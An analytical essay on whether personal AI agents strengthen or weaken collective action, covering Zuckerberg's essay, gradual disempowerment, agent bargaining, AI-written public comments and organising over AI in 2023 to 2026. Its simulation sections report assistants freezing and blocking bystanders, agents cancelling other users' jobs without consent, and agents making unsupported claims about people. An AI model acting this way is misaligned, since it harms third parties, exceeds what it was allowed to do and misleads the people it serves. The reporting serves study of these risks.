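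In one of the Meta essay's thought experiments, only one person has a superintelligent lawyer, which gives him an unfair advantage in court even when he is in the wrong. Zuckerberg argues that if everyone had such a lawyer, courts would be fairer than they are now, when one side can often afford a better lawyer than the other. He makes the same argument about cybersecurity. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and fix weaknesses.

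Zuckerberg doubts that any single AI could be good for everybody, because people want incompatible things. He therefore thinks the most dangerous course is for laboratories to keep their strongest models to themselves, even for responsible reasons. Meta plans to offer free versions to billions of people, release some open source models that anyone can download and run, and provide a private mode in which even Meta cannot see a user's information. It also promises agents that pursue their users' goals instead of the company's. Zuckerberg says he should not be the only judge of Meta's models, and that the company's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing them.

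The lawyer example is persuasive for disputes like Gregory Baker's, which depended on an existing law. But even a superintelligent lawyer cannot enforce a staffing ratio that no law or contract sets. A carer and her colleagues would have to campaign for one, and a loyal agent might advise her to leave the campaigning to her colleagues, since she would benefit from the new ratio anyway. Players in the experiments Ostrom reviewed began by contributing to the common fund, but an agent built to maximise its user's payoff would have contributed nothing. An agent that knew its user wanted to do her share might contribute, so a great deal depends on what the agent counts as her goals.

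### Who controls the agents

Brandtzaeg replied that giving everyone an agent would not give them equal power, because a few companies would still own the data centres and models that every agent needs. He called this an "illusion of decentralization". He also objected to Zuckerberg's plan to auction extra computing power, since auctions favour people who can pay over people in need.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decades that AI should be widely distributed, shared Zuckerberg's goal but made a similar criticism. According to Shimabukuro (2026), he distinguished a balance of power among a system's users from a balance of power over the system itself. A tenant's agent and her landlord's agent might be evenly matched while both ran on Meta's computers, on terms neither could change. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in 2025, users had to plead with the company to get it back.

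Open models are a partial answer, because a company cannot take back a copy that someone has already downloaded. But the best models need more computing power than most people own, so most would still have to rent it from somebody.

Brandtzaeg also pointed to a case that New Mexico's attorney general brought against Meta. Days before the essay appeared, a New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund to address harms from its products. A jury had already found that Meta misled people about the safety of its platforms, which led to a separate penalty of $375 million. Individual users with good lawyers might have won compensation for themselves, but the state could seek a remedy for everyone.

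Other critics think Zuckerberg worries about the wrong danger. Platformer objects that he treats AI safety as a question of who holds power, when it is unclear whether anyone can control the most capable systems. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path leads to "human replacement and disempowerment" and called on governments to arrange a pause.

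To keep AI under control, Zuckerberg wants people to direct most of the world's computing power and several laboratories' models to check each other. He also argues that people won't adopt agents they cannot trust, so if billions of people use and scrutinise them, we will have solved the problem of making AI serve individuals. That inference is weak, because people can trust an agent that is bad for them. In Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to the conversations most likely to distort their beliefs or decisions.

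### When institutions stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues warn that a person could have an agent that served her perfectly and still be powerless if companies and governments no longer needed her. Like Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, they think institutions look after people partly because institutions depend on people's work, taxes and consent. They argue that people could lose power even if no AI rebelled and no dictator seized control.

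Suppose a bank replaces most of its staff with AI because its competitors have done so. Its former employees pay less tax, and the government comes to rely more on taxes from companies that own AI. The government then has less reason to keep its citizens healthy and content, and more reason to keep those companies from leaving. If AI also does the work of clerks, police and soldiers, fewer people could stop the government by refusing to cooperate. AI also produces more of what people read and watch, including arguments for handing more decisions to AI. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. For example, people who earn less have less political influence to protect their incomes. All this could happen even if every AI did what its owner wanted.

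Tom Davidson, an AI risk researcher, is less worried. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that well-behaved AI could make better decisions than the people now in charge and so increase our effective control over events. He says refusing to hand decisions to it could be "a grave mistake". He also thinks that because the danger would grow slowly, people could study it and use AI to help them respond, whereas a coup might leave no time.

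Time to respond helps only if people can agree on a response and carry it out. Governments have understood climate change for decades and still done too little about it. The history of monarchy partly supports both sides. British ministers still govern in the King's name, so formal authority can long outlast real power. But English kings lost much of their power in a civil war and a revolution, and voters might also fight to keep theirs.

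Citizens could perhaps replace their wages by owning shares in AI companies or by voting to tax those companies. Either could work as long as the law protected it. But someone who lives on a government payment cannot strike if the government cuts it, whereas a worker who loses her savings can earn more. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people should secure these legal protections while strikes can still harm employers, as the American dockworkers did with their contract.

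### One company against many agents

Kulveit and colleagues recommended AI delegates that could speak for people's interests, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, considers this one of the best approaches. But in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit argues that such agents would help only marginally, because companies and governments would have agents too and could pay for much more powerful ones.

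Kulveit thinks the gap between a company's AI and an individual's would differ from today's inequality between their lawyers. A company currently relies on human thinking, so a clever customer can sometimes outwit it. He expects the customer to lose once she has to rely on a cheap AI against the company's best one. Even if every agent were equally capable, a company's agents could share information and follow one plan, while the agents of millions of people with different goals would struggle to agree.

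Whether personal agents would balance power depends heavily on whether people pool their resources. Suppose a company with 1,000 flats overcharges each tenant by $200 a year. It has $200,000 at stake and spends a tenth of that, $20,000, on AI to defend the charge. A tenant who spends a tenth of what she has at stake spends $20. If the tenants fight separately, each has $20 of AI against the company's $20,000, and the company can reuse the same arguments against all of them. If they pool their money, they also have $20,000. A tenants' association would do this for them, but each tenant would again be tempted to let the others pay.

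Kulveit may exaggerate how well large organisations coordinate, since departments in the same company often compete. In the comments on his essay, one reader argued that individuals' agents could coordinate much better than human negotiators if the agents shared enough values, so companies would not have all the advantage. Another proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful agent and have these agents debate under fixed rules, like a legislature as large as the population. The government would also have to ban more powerful private agents, because otherwise the rich would buy them.

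Kulveit concludes that people need something like a state whose purpose is to empower them. Citizens would have to organise, either to persuade a government to take on that purpose or to build the giant parliament.

### Bargaining made cheap

Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind, is much more hopeful about what agents could do together. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, which he wrote in a personal capacity, draws on the economist Ronald Coase. Coase argued that a polluter and his neighbour could settle their conflict by a private deal if bargaining took little effort or money. In practice, it is hard to find everyone affected, agree on terms and enforce them. Krier thinks this difficulty is the main reason we rely on governments to make rules, and that AI agents could remove most of it.

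If a child on your street had asthma, her parents' agent could ask delivery lorries for a high price to enter the street, and each lorry's agent would decide whether to pay or take another route. If a neighbour in labour needed to get to hospital, everyone's agents could lower their price to clear the road.

In Krier's most relevant example, a factory wants to increase its emissions. The agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price for accepting the pollution. Krier calls this a "digital union" and says it solves the collective action problem. It could certainly solve part of that problem, because organising 10,000 people usually takes months of spare-time work, and residents who would have supported a campaign may never hear of it.

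But whether the coalition works depends on who has the legal right to decide. If the residents can refuse the pollution, the factory has to buy their consent. If the factory is entitled to pollute, the residents have to pay it to stop, and each can again free ride on the others. Suppose a filter costs $1 million and is worth $300 to each of the 10,000 residents, or $3 million in all. If each resident is charged according to how much their agent says they value clean air, a loyal agent will say that its user doesn't mind the smoke. The agents could instead buy the filter only if 8,000 residents pay $125 each. But a resident's decision then matters only if exactly 7,999 others sign up. Otherwise she does no worse, and often better, by keeping her $125. A council could avoid the problem by taxing each resident $100.

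When residents do have the right to refuse, some may hold out for more money. Krier considers a developer who needs every homeowner's consent. Each homeowner privately enters the least she would accept, and software uses these figures to produce one offer, with the same payment for everyone. A homeowner can sometimes gain by exaggerating, although Krier argues that nobody does. Suppose three homeowners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $60,000, and the developer can afford $240,000. Satisfying all three with equal payments takes $60,000 each, or $180,000 in total. If the third homeowner claims to need $75,000, the total rises to $225,000, which the developer can still afford, and she gains $15,000. Krier also proposes charging people who keep asking too much a percentage of whatever price they name.

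Agents might do more for people who are willing to act if enough others will. If agents had compared people's thresholds in the version of Granovetter's crowd that stopped at one broken window, they would have found that all 100 people would act if all the others did. Workers considering a strike could learn the same about themselves without anyone going first.

The workers would still have to walk out on the day of the strike. Krier suggests that agents could hold money in escrow and keep track of who breaks promises, but a deposit can't give a worker the courage to strike. Agents would also pass on promises by computer, which Ostrom found much weaker than promises made face to face. An employer could register fake workers to learn the strikers' plans, so the workers would need a way to confirm who was real.

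Krier acknowledges the problem of unequal wealth. A poor farmer may accept a low price from a factory for the right to pollute his land because he needs cash, even though the smoke harms him as much as it would harm a rich man. Krier suggests that governments could give everyone credits to pay for a good agent, and that communities could make some decisions by equal votes instead of money. Credits would give the farmer a better negotiator, but he would still need the cash. A reader on the Cosmos Institute site, where the essay appeared, commented that someone with a more powerful agent might trick the payment system and bribe whoever came to enforce the rules.

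The promises a government makes to citizens in return for their support are the hardest to enforce, because no higher authority can make it keep its word. Krier answers that public records and automatic audits would make breaking a promise politically damaging. But that would be true only if enough people punished the government, by voting it out or refusing to cooperate. His solution therefore relies on the kind of organised public that personal AI might weaken.

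Krier also accepts that no payment could make some risks acceptable. If AI made it easy to create a devastating pathogen, the state would have to forbid doing so, since a terrorist would not bargain. Many of the AI laws people want concern dangers like this, so they fall outside his system.

The companies that make agents also have their own interests. *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter from the National Bureau of Economic Research, predicts that agents will dramatically cut the cost of bargaining, but notes that companies will design and make money from them. It adds that much will depend on whether agents can work across platforms or only within one. Ten thousand residents could not form Krier's coalition if half of them used agents that could not negotiate with the other half's.

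Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes a planned test of these ideas, in which agents will introduce people to one another at an event, propose dinners and negotiate community decisions. In a thesis for the British government research agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) imagines agents that can "cheaply mobilise, negotiate, and verify on our behalf".

### Simulations of agents in shared spaces

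For now, the best evidence comes from simulations. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied how an assistant that helps one person affects someone else nearby in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They placed a simulated user, a bystander and an AI assistant on a grid of 25 squares with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each pursued their own goals, and the assistant learned to help only the user.

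Yang and colleagues measured how much the bystander's choices affected where she ended up three moves later. For a single move, if she picks at random among four moves that each lead to a different square, her choice provides 2 bits of information about where she ends up. If boxes surround her, every choice leaves her in the same place, and the measure is zero. The researchers said the assistant "disempowered" her if her total over the run was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

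They trained some assistants to widen the user's options and others to guess her goal and help her reach it. Each row of this table covers 100 randomly generated layouts.

| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost influence: widening the user's options | Bystander lost influence: pursuing the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
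| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts, the assistant moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. In others, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never freed her because the user had no reason to go there. An assistant that could freeze the bystander for three turns did so whenever she moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-guessing version treated her movements as interference.

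The middling percentages are weak evidence of harm. If any loss counts, an assistant with no consistent effect on bystanders might score around 50% by chance. The difference between 27% and 96% in the last row is much more informative, because the layouts and powers were the same and only the assistant's objective differed. Yang and colleagues also trained the assistant to help both people equally. The bystander then gained influence in 52% of the 106 layouts where she had previously lost it, with no significant effect in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals.

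Zuckerberg could fairly reply that the bystander had no agent, whereas he proposes to give her one. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) came closer to testing that proposal. It compared one agent for everyone with one agent per person in 77 scenarios where people shared something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. Each personal agent at first knew only its own user's request, but in the main version the agents could message each other.

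In the first setting, between four and 16 researchers had jobs to run overnight, but their budget was too small to run every job. In one scenario, four researchers wanted a total of 288 million tokens, the units in which AI companies measure use, and had 100 million. In the second setting, programmers raced to get their corrections into shared software before a deadline. In the clinic setting, agents had to book urgent patients by moving routine appointments, then find new times for the patients they had moved. The table gives the average result as a percentage of the best possible result. For the clinic, it gives the percentage of urgent cases in which the agents booked the urgent patient and rebooked everyone they had moved.

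| Shared resource | Claude Opus 5: one shared agent | Claude Opus 5: one agent each | Claude Sonnet 5: one shared agent | Claude Sonnet 5: one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one person had a specific request, such as eating early because of medication. A shared agent met the request about twice as often as separate agents. The separate agents nearly always sent the request to whichever agent placed the order, but that agent often paid before receiving it. In more than half of the runs with Claude models, an agent also made a claim about a person that its information didn't support.

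Larger groups did worse, which broadly fits Olson's theory. When four researchers shared the budget, 66% of the Sonnet 5 agents acted at least once, compared with only 10% when 16 shared it. GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without their consent, about four to seven times a night. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, but a researcher could still lose her work overnight.

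Simple rules closed much of the gap between separate agents and a shared one. At the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to stop brushing off urgent patients, to act on information from relatives and to book before ending the call. Separate Opus 5 agents then succeeded in 95% of cases, better than the shared agent. For the computing budget, adding a leader with no jobs of its own improved the results at every group size. When the leader also had instructions to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight did better than with one shared agent. A leader did not help with meals and trips, but blocking payment until the paying agent had read its messages did.

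These results count against the idea that giving everyone an agent is enough to produce good outcomes. They don't show that everyone should share one. Whoever controlled a shared agent would decide whose job mattered most, which is the concentration of power that Zuckerberg fears. Separate agents that follow common rules, or accept a leader, look more like a well-run association. But in the simulations, the researchers wrote the rules and appointed the leader. Real people would have to agree on both, and some would object.

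Agents can also fail together because they are too similar. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that chose among services with limited capacity. A group could have completed eight requests, but groups with the same information left some of that capacity unused. In two models, results were much better when each agent received a different random number than when all received the same one, even though the numbers were the same overall. If millions of people relied on a few companies' models, their agents might crowd into the same choices.

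The simulated users in these experiments could not get angry, quit or make friends with each other. No company tried to divide them, and none of them had to decide whether to spend an evening at a meeting. The experiments can therefore show how agents mishandle a shared budget, but not whether people with agents would still join a union. Better models may fix some of the failures, such as unread messages, but a more capable agent would only be better at free riding.

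### Petitions and comments that take no effort

Agents can influence officials without bargaining, simply by writing to them. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in southern California, voted 7–5 against new clean-air rules on heating. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, while most agenda items attract fewer than ten. According to Canary Media, the Los Angeles Times later revealed that a consultant with ties to industry had hired CiviClick, a company that sells AI-powered software for such campaigns. The newspaper thought the comments had almost certainly influenced the vote.

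The agency suspected that something was wrong and contacted about 175 of the senders. Five replied, and three of them said they had not sent a comment, according to Planning Magazine. That is alarming, but five replies are too few to estimate how many of the other 20,000 senders never wrote. Even if the five were typical, the share could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The agency did not conclude that AI wrote the comments. Government Technology quotes CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, describing the campaign as "grueling work" that contacted more than half a million people. If so, at most about 4% of them responded, and many of the comments may have come from people who really opposed the rules.

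California lawmakers asked the attorney general to investigate. State senator Ben Allen told CleanTechnica (2026) that regulators can do their jobs only when public comments "reflect the views of real people".

Sending comments in other people's names is fraud, and an agency can catch some of it by checking identities. The South Coast district is considering a system that would require human verification. But these checks don't show how much each person cares, which officials used to be able to infer from the effort of writing. Suppose a rule matters a great deal to 100 people in a town and slightly to another 900. If a letter takes an hour to write, 50 of the first group and nine of the second might send one, so about 85% of the letters come from people who care deeply. If AI writes the letters, 90 of the first group and 450 of the second might send one. Officials then hear from 540 real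 residents instead of 59, but only about 17% of the letters come from people who care deeply.

For some purposes the second set of letters is better. It includes letters from people who work nights, write poorly or find officials intimidating, so it gives a fuller picture of what the town thinks. If every resident's agent commented on every proposal, officials would have something like a permanent opinion poll. They would also have to trust that the agents reported their users' views accurately, even when the proposal was to regulate the company that made the agents.

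A politician has more to fear from 50 people who will campaign against her than from 500 who let their agents send an email, and she can't identify those 50 from an opinion poll. Officials may therefore give more weight to actions that still take effort, such as attending a hearing or paying monthly dues to a group. That would help unions and residents' associations, whose members already do both. But officials would then give less attention to the night workers and hesitant writers for whom AI had only just made it easier to be heard.

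## 2023 to 2026: how people have organised over AI

Campaigns about AI multiplied after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, while personal AI went from very few users to more than a billion in 2026. Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI, dozens of American towns voted against data centres, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to slow the technology. This is rough evidence that personal AI did not quickly make people less able to act together.

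This test can rule out only a fast and general collapse. AI also gave people new reasons to organise, such as threatened jobs and higher electricity bills. Nobody can observe how many people would have campaigned with the same grievances but no chatbots.

### A strike and a quieter deal in Hollywood

In May 2023 about 11,500 film and television writers went on strike over pay, staffing and AI. Their union, the Writers Guild of America, had asked the studios to agree that AI would not write or rewrite scripts. The studios had offered annual meetings to discuss technology. The strike lasted 148 days, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023). Under the contract that ended it, studios must tell a writer if material they give her came from AI, and they cannot make her use AI.

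The guild could draw on its officers, its dues and its experience of a long strike in 2007 and 2008 to overcome free riding. Its contracts also provide health insurance, which a writer can't get from a chatbot, even one that can explain her contract to her. The Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* describes rules under which a writer qualified by earning $46,759 in a year, but the studios' contributions covered the average cost of care only for someone earning nearly $190,000. At the old contribution rate of 13%, the studios paid in about $6,000 for a writer who only just qualified, while care cost about $25,000 on average.

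In 2026 the guild and the studios reached a tentative deal after less than a month of talks (Ulaby, 2026, *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union*). The health fund was a main focus, and the guild expects it to receive at least $321 million in extra contributions over four years. On AI, the writers kept their 2023 protections and gained a right to written notice when a studio licenses their work to train a commercial AI system. The guild can then request talks, including on payment. The studios did not agree to pay for such use, although *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (Italy Meets Hollywood, 2026) calls payment a key union demand.

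The writers probably had less leverage than in 2023, because the industry had shrunk and their health costs had been rising by 13% a year. Their contract runs until May 2030, a year longer than usual. Unions normally promise not to strike while a contract is in force, so AI could change a great deal before the writers can next threaten a walkout.

The actors' union also agreed a four-year contract in 2026. More than 90% of voters approved it, but only about 19% of eligible members voted, according to *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026). About 38% had voted on the contract that ended the actors' 2023 strike. The talks in 2026 had been calm and people expected the contract to pass, which may explain the lower turnout, but members could also have been losing interest in the union.

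### Towns that voted against data centres

In November 2026, voters in 10 American states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters opposed data centre development, and that citizens rather than elected officials started more than half of the measures. In Ohio, a new bipartisan group called Conserve Ohio supported charter changes in ten cities and villages. All ten passed, several with more than 70% of the vote, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

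Collective action theory would predict this. A data centre's neighbours bear much of the noise and pollution, and in a village each signature on a petition makes a noticeable difference. Only 14% of Americans say they would be willing to live close to a data centre, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*. Opponents could also build on older groups. In Memphis, Black-led environmental organisations had already challenged pollution from a data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI. In northern Florida, an organiser for Black Voters Matter told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centres at almost every door he knocked on.

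Local opponents of data centres have won results they can enforce. Voters in Monterey Park, California, permanently banned data centres, and at least 67 other towns had temporary bans by the middle of 2026, according to The Week's *The data center backlash*. At least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, were rejected or cancelled in the first three months of 2026. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott, once enthusiastic about data centres, halted approvals in August. In Georgia, where electricity prices had become an election issue, Democrats won control of the utility commission for the first time since 1996.

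Some victories came too late. Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted two to one to require city leaders to get voters' approval before giving large projects tax breaks. According to Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026), the measure could not affect the $15 billion OpenAI and Oracle project that had provoked the vote. Business groups then challenged the measure in court.

National campaigns have achieved less. *Demands for Data Center Moratoriums Surge* (Gurley, 2025) reported that more than 230 organisations asked Congress in December 2025 for a national moratorium on new data centres. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to pause construction until AI safeguards were in place, but Congress has not passed it. Companies have kept building, and can try another town if one rejects them. *Big Tech Lost in Monterey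 Park* (Pacific Research Institute, 2026) counts 81 rejections or restrictions so far in 2026, up from 49 in all of 2025, but also 769 data centres under construction.

Even a successful ban on data centres gives a town no say in how an AI model behaves. Many voters cared mainly about electricity bills and land. The American Infrastructure Alliance, a coalition of companies and construction unions that opposes moratoriums, found that 67% of people it polled in Ohio viewed data centres unfavourably and 18% favourably. After the alliance told them that data centres would pledge to keep electricity cheap, create jobs and pay taxes, more viewed them favourably than unfavourably (Nichols, 2026, *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*). The alliance has an interest in that result, but if it is roughly right, companies could end much of the opposition by paying more of the cost of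 the power they use, without changing their AI.

### Letters from inside the companies

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at launch and later 1,171. The signatories wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" its work. This is a collective action problem among companies, because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow all the companies together.

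John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge". An engineer who privately worries about the pace of AI can now see how many of her colleagues share her concern.

However, the signatories made no threats. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Employees who sign alongside their bosses take little risk and put little pressure on them. Even if the government granted the whole request, no company would have to slow down until somebody used the new tools.

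Employees of AI companies have sometimes used their leverage more directly. In 2018 thousands of Google workers signed a letter against Project Maven, which analysed drone footage for the US military. About a dozen resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* attributes such successes partly to the scarcity of AI talent, but says this kind of activism seems to have declined.

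Employees can also use their leverage to weaken control over an AI company. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned and the board resigned. He was back within days, and most of the board left. The employees had defeated one of the few bodies with formal power over the company, a board that was meant to put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put at risk.

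### Why American unions disagree

American unions could turn local opposition to data centres into a national campaign, but they disagree about whether to join in. Electricians, plumbers and ironworkers build data centres, and other work has been harder to find. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that private nonresidential construction spending, excluding data centres, was nearly 8% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier. Spending on data centres reached a record $6.5 billion in July. In Northern Virginia, a local branch of the electricians' union took on hundreds of new apprentices.

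The electricians' union and several other construction unions joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone in the American Infrastructure Alliance. National union leaders told Levy (*Data center controversies have transformed midterms*) that their membership was growing faster than they had ever seen. Union members often attend packed council meetings to answer complaints about data centres, which company executives rarely do. AI has increased membership and participation in these unions, and members use their organisation to help AI companies build data centres.

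The American Federation of Teachers works with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic on a programme that trains teachers to use AI. Its president, Randi Weingarten, says the union does not support a national moratorium. Yet the union also helps to fund Guardrails Alliance, a campaign group that wants to make AI companies' money "politically toxic", according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). A union can reasonably want both training for its members and tougher laws for the companies that provide it, but such a partnership gives the companies something they could threaten to withdraw.

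Other unions have more to lose from AI. The Teamsters, who represent many drivers, want a human "safety operator" in every robotaxi and self-driving truck. Tyler Turner, president of a union for office and professional employees, argued that labour must unite against data centres because of the technology they make possible. After the midterms, the labour organiser Stephen Lerner made a similar appeal in *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (Portside, 2026).

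These disagreements arise because each union exists to protect its own members. An electricians' leader who opposed data centres would be asking members to give up their jobs to protect those of office workers in another union. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) quotes Arthur Wheaton, a labour specialist at Cornell University, as saying that "there is no single voice for labor". The AFL-CIO, which includes unions on both sides, has concentrated on less divisive demands. For example, it wants states to restrict AI surveillance of workers and require human oversight when AI makes health care decisions.

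British unions look more united. The Trades Union Congress unanimously passed a motion in 2026 calling for workers to have a voice in how AI changes their jobs, according to CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *CWU Tech / UTAW* (2026). But the motion does not bind employers, and a general statement is much easier to agree on than whether to build a particular data centre.

### Money in the midterms

The 2026 American elections were the first in which groups on both sides of the argument over AI spent heavily on general-election races. They used super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Gage puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million, of which groups that want light regulation spent $27.9 million and groups that want stricter rules spent $44.4 million.

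Leading the Future, funded by technology investors and OpenAI's president, backed candidates in three competitive general-election races and lost all three. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which attack candidates they consider too friendly to the industry, opposed ten candidates between them, and all ten lost, including Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, whom both groups opposed.

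Most of those ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so many would probably have lost anyway. Public First, a network that favours stricter AI rules, supports candidates from both parties. Of the candidates it supported that Gage names, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. The comparison is rough, but party should have mattered less if voters had been choosing mainly on AI. The Democratic gains do not so easily explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed.

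Much of the money for stricter rules also came from inside the industry. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm. This fits the theory of critical mass, but it means the campaign depends heavily on a company that would have to obey the rules. The campaign could weaken quickly if Anthropic changed its mind.

In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This suggests that many people cared, though the question did not separate electricity bills from other concerns about AI. The election did not change any federal rule on AI, and the new members of Congress take office in January 2027.

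### Protest, members and enforceable results

A large protest may not leave an organisation behind, and an organisation may grow without putting pressure on AI companies. The table therefore lists separately what people did, who belonged to an organisation, and what they can now enforce.

| Campaign | What people did | Who belonged | What they can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollywood writers | 148-day strike in 2023, quick deal in 2026 | An established union | Limits on studios' use of AI until 2030, but no payment for training |
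| Data centre opponents | 41 local votes in November 2026, plus petitions and protests | Older environmental groups and new local ones | Bans and other limits on building, mostly local |
| AI company employees | 1,171 signatures | No membership organisation | Nothing so far |
| Construction unions | Lobbying for data centres | Growing unions | Construction agreements that give members work |
| Election groups for stricter AI rules | $44.4 million in spending | Mostly donors | Nothing so far |

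The writers and the data centre opponents have achieved the strongest results, and both had leverage over something the companies needed. Studios could not make many programmes without writers, and developers could not build without permission. The writers had a long-established union, but some of the residents' groups were new, so people can still form organisations while AI spreads. Groups such as Conserve Ohio may not last once they have stopped a project, since winning can remove the reason people joined, but it is too early to know.

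Neighbours of data centres, members of existing unions and AI company employees have organised more than ordinary users, who are by far the largest group that AI affects. Those who organised had something particular at stake or already knew each other, while ordinary users rarely meet and have less obvious reasons to act.

### Whether satisfied users protect AI companies

In *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020), the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen gave a further reason to doubt that users will help to control technology companies. They argued that platforms such as Amazon and Uber have a special kind of power because consumers rely on them every day. When a government threatens to regulate a platform, its customers may see this as an attack on a service they like and side with the company. Politicians fear those customers, so the company doesn't have to threaten to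 move jobs elsewhere.

One example is from New York in 2015, when Mayor Bill de Blasio wanted to limit the number of Uber cars. Uber added a feature to its app that showed customers the long waits they could supposedly expect under his plan, and the city dropped the plan within days. Culpepper and Thelen argued that this protection weakens when events lead people to think as citizens instead of consumers, as Facebook's users did after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over their personal data. New York did limit the number of Uber cars in 2018, after several taxi drivers had killed themselves and public attention had turned to drivers' debts and low pay.

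If the argument applies to AI, people could stay in their unions and clubs and still oppose rules that would make their chatbots slower or less friendly. They might be even more loyal to a personal assistant than to a taxi app, since the assistant has personal information about them and helps with much more of their lives.

Users campaigned online to save GPT-4o under the label #keep4o. In a 2026 study of 1,482 social media posts about the campaign, Huiqian Lai found that people were attached to the model mainly because they had built it into their work or formed a bond with it. Lai also found that losing the choice of model helped to turn private disappointment into a protest about users' rights. So ordinary users can organise quickly, even without a shared workplace or neighbourhood, and they can turn against a company whose product they love.

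But these users wanted to keep the product. If a regulator had ordered OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4o because it flattered people too much, many of them would probably have fought the regulator, as Culpepper and Thelen would expect. They also had no contract or law to hold OpenAI to its concession, which lasted about six months. In February 2026 the company withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

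Later that month, after OpenAI agreed to supply AI to the US Defense Department, a campaign urged people to cancel ChatGPT. Removals of the app from American phones nearly quadrupled in a day, according to the analytics firm Sensor Tower. Within days, OpenAI added limits on domestic surveillance to the agreement. AI company employees had also protested, so users may not have been the main cause of the change. But people can switch to a rival chatbot in minutes, so customer loyalty protects chatbot companies less than it protected Uber.

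Data centre supporters have also appealed to consumers. Don Slaiman of the electricians' union in Northern Virginia argued in the New York Times that people who want to keep enjoying streaming, online banking and chatbots should support data centres. The November votes suggest that this did not persuade many people who might have to live near one. But a voter in Ohio could vote to ban a data centre from her town and keep using ChatGPT, so she did not have to choose between them. A national rule that removed features from her chatbot would be a harder test of her support for restrictions on AI.

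### What surveys can show about AI users

Many people use AI and also want rules for it. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). About 66% said they used AI regularly, and 70% thought it needed regulation. Even if everyone else wanted regulation, at least 36% of all respondents must have been regular users who wanted it too.

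Personal AI might still make people less interested in acting together to govern AI. Gallup found that 71% of Americans oppose AI data centres in their area, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that only 17% expect AI to have a positive effect on the country, according to The Voice of San Francisco. But these totals combine heavy users with people who have never tried a chatbot, so they don't show whether using AI changes people's views.

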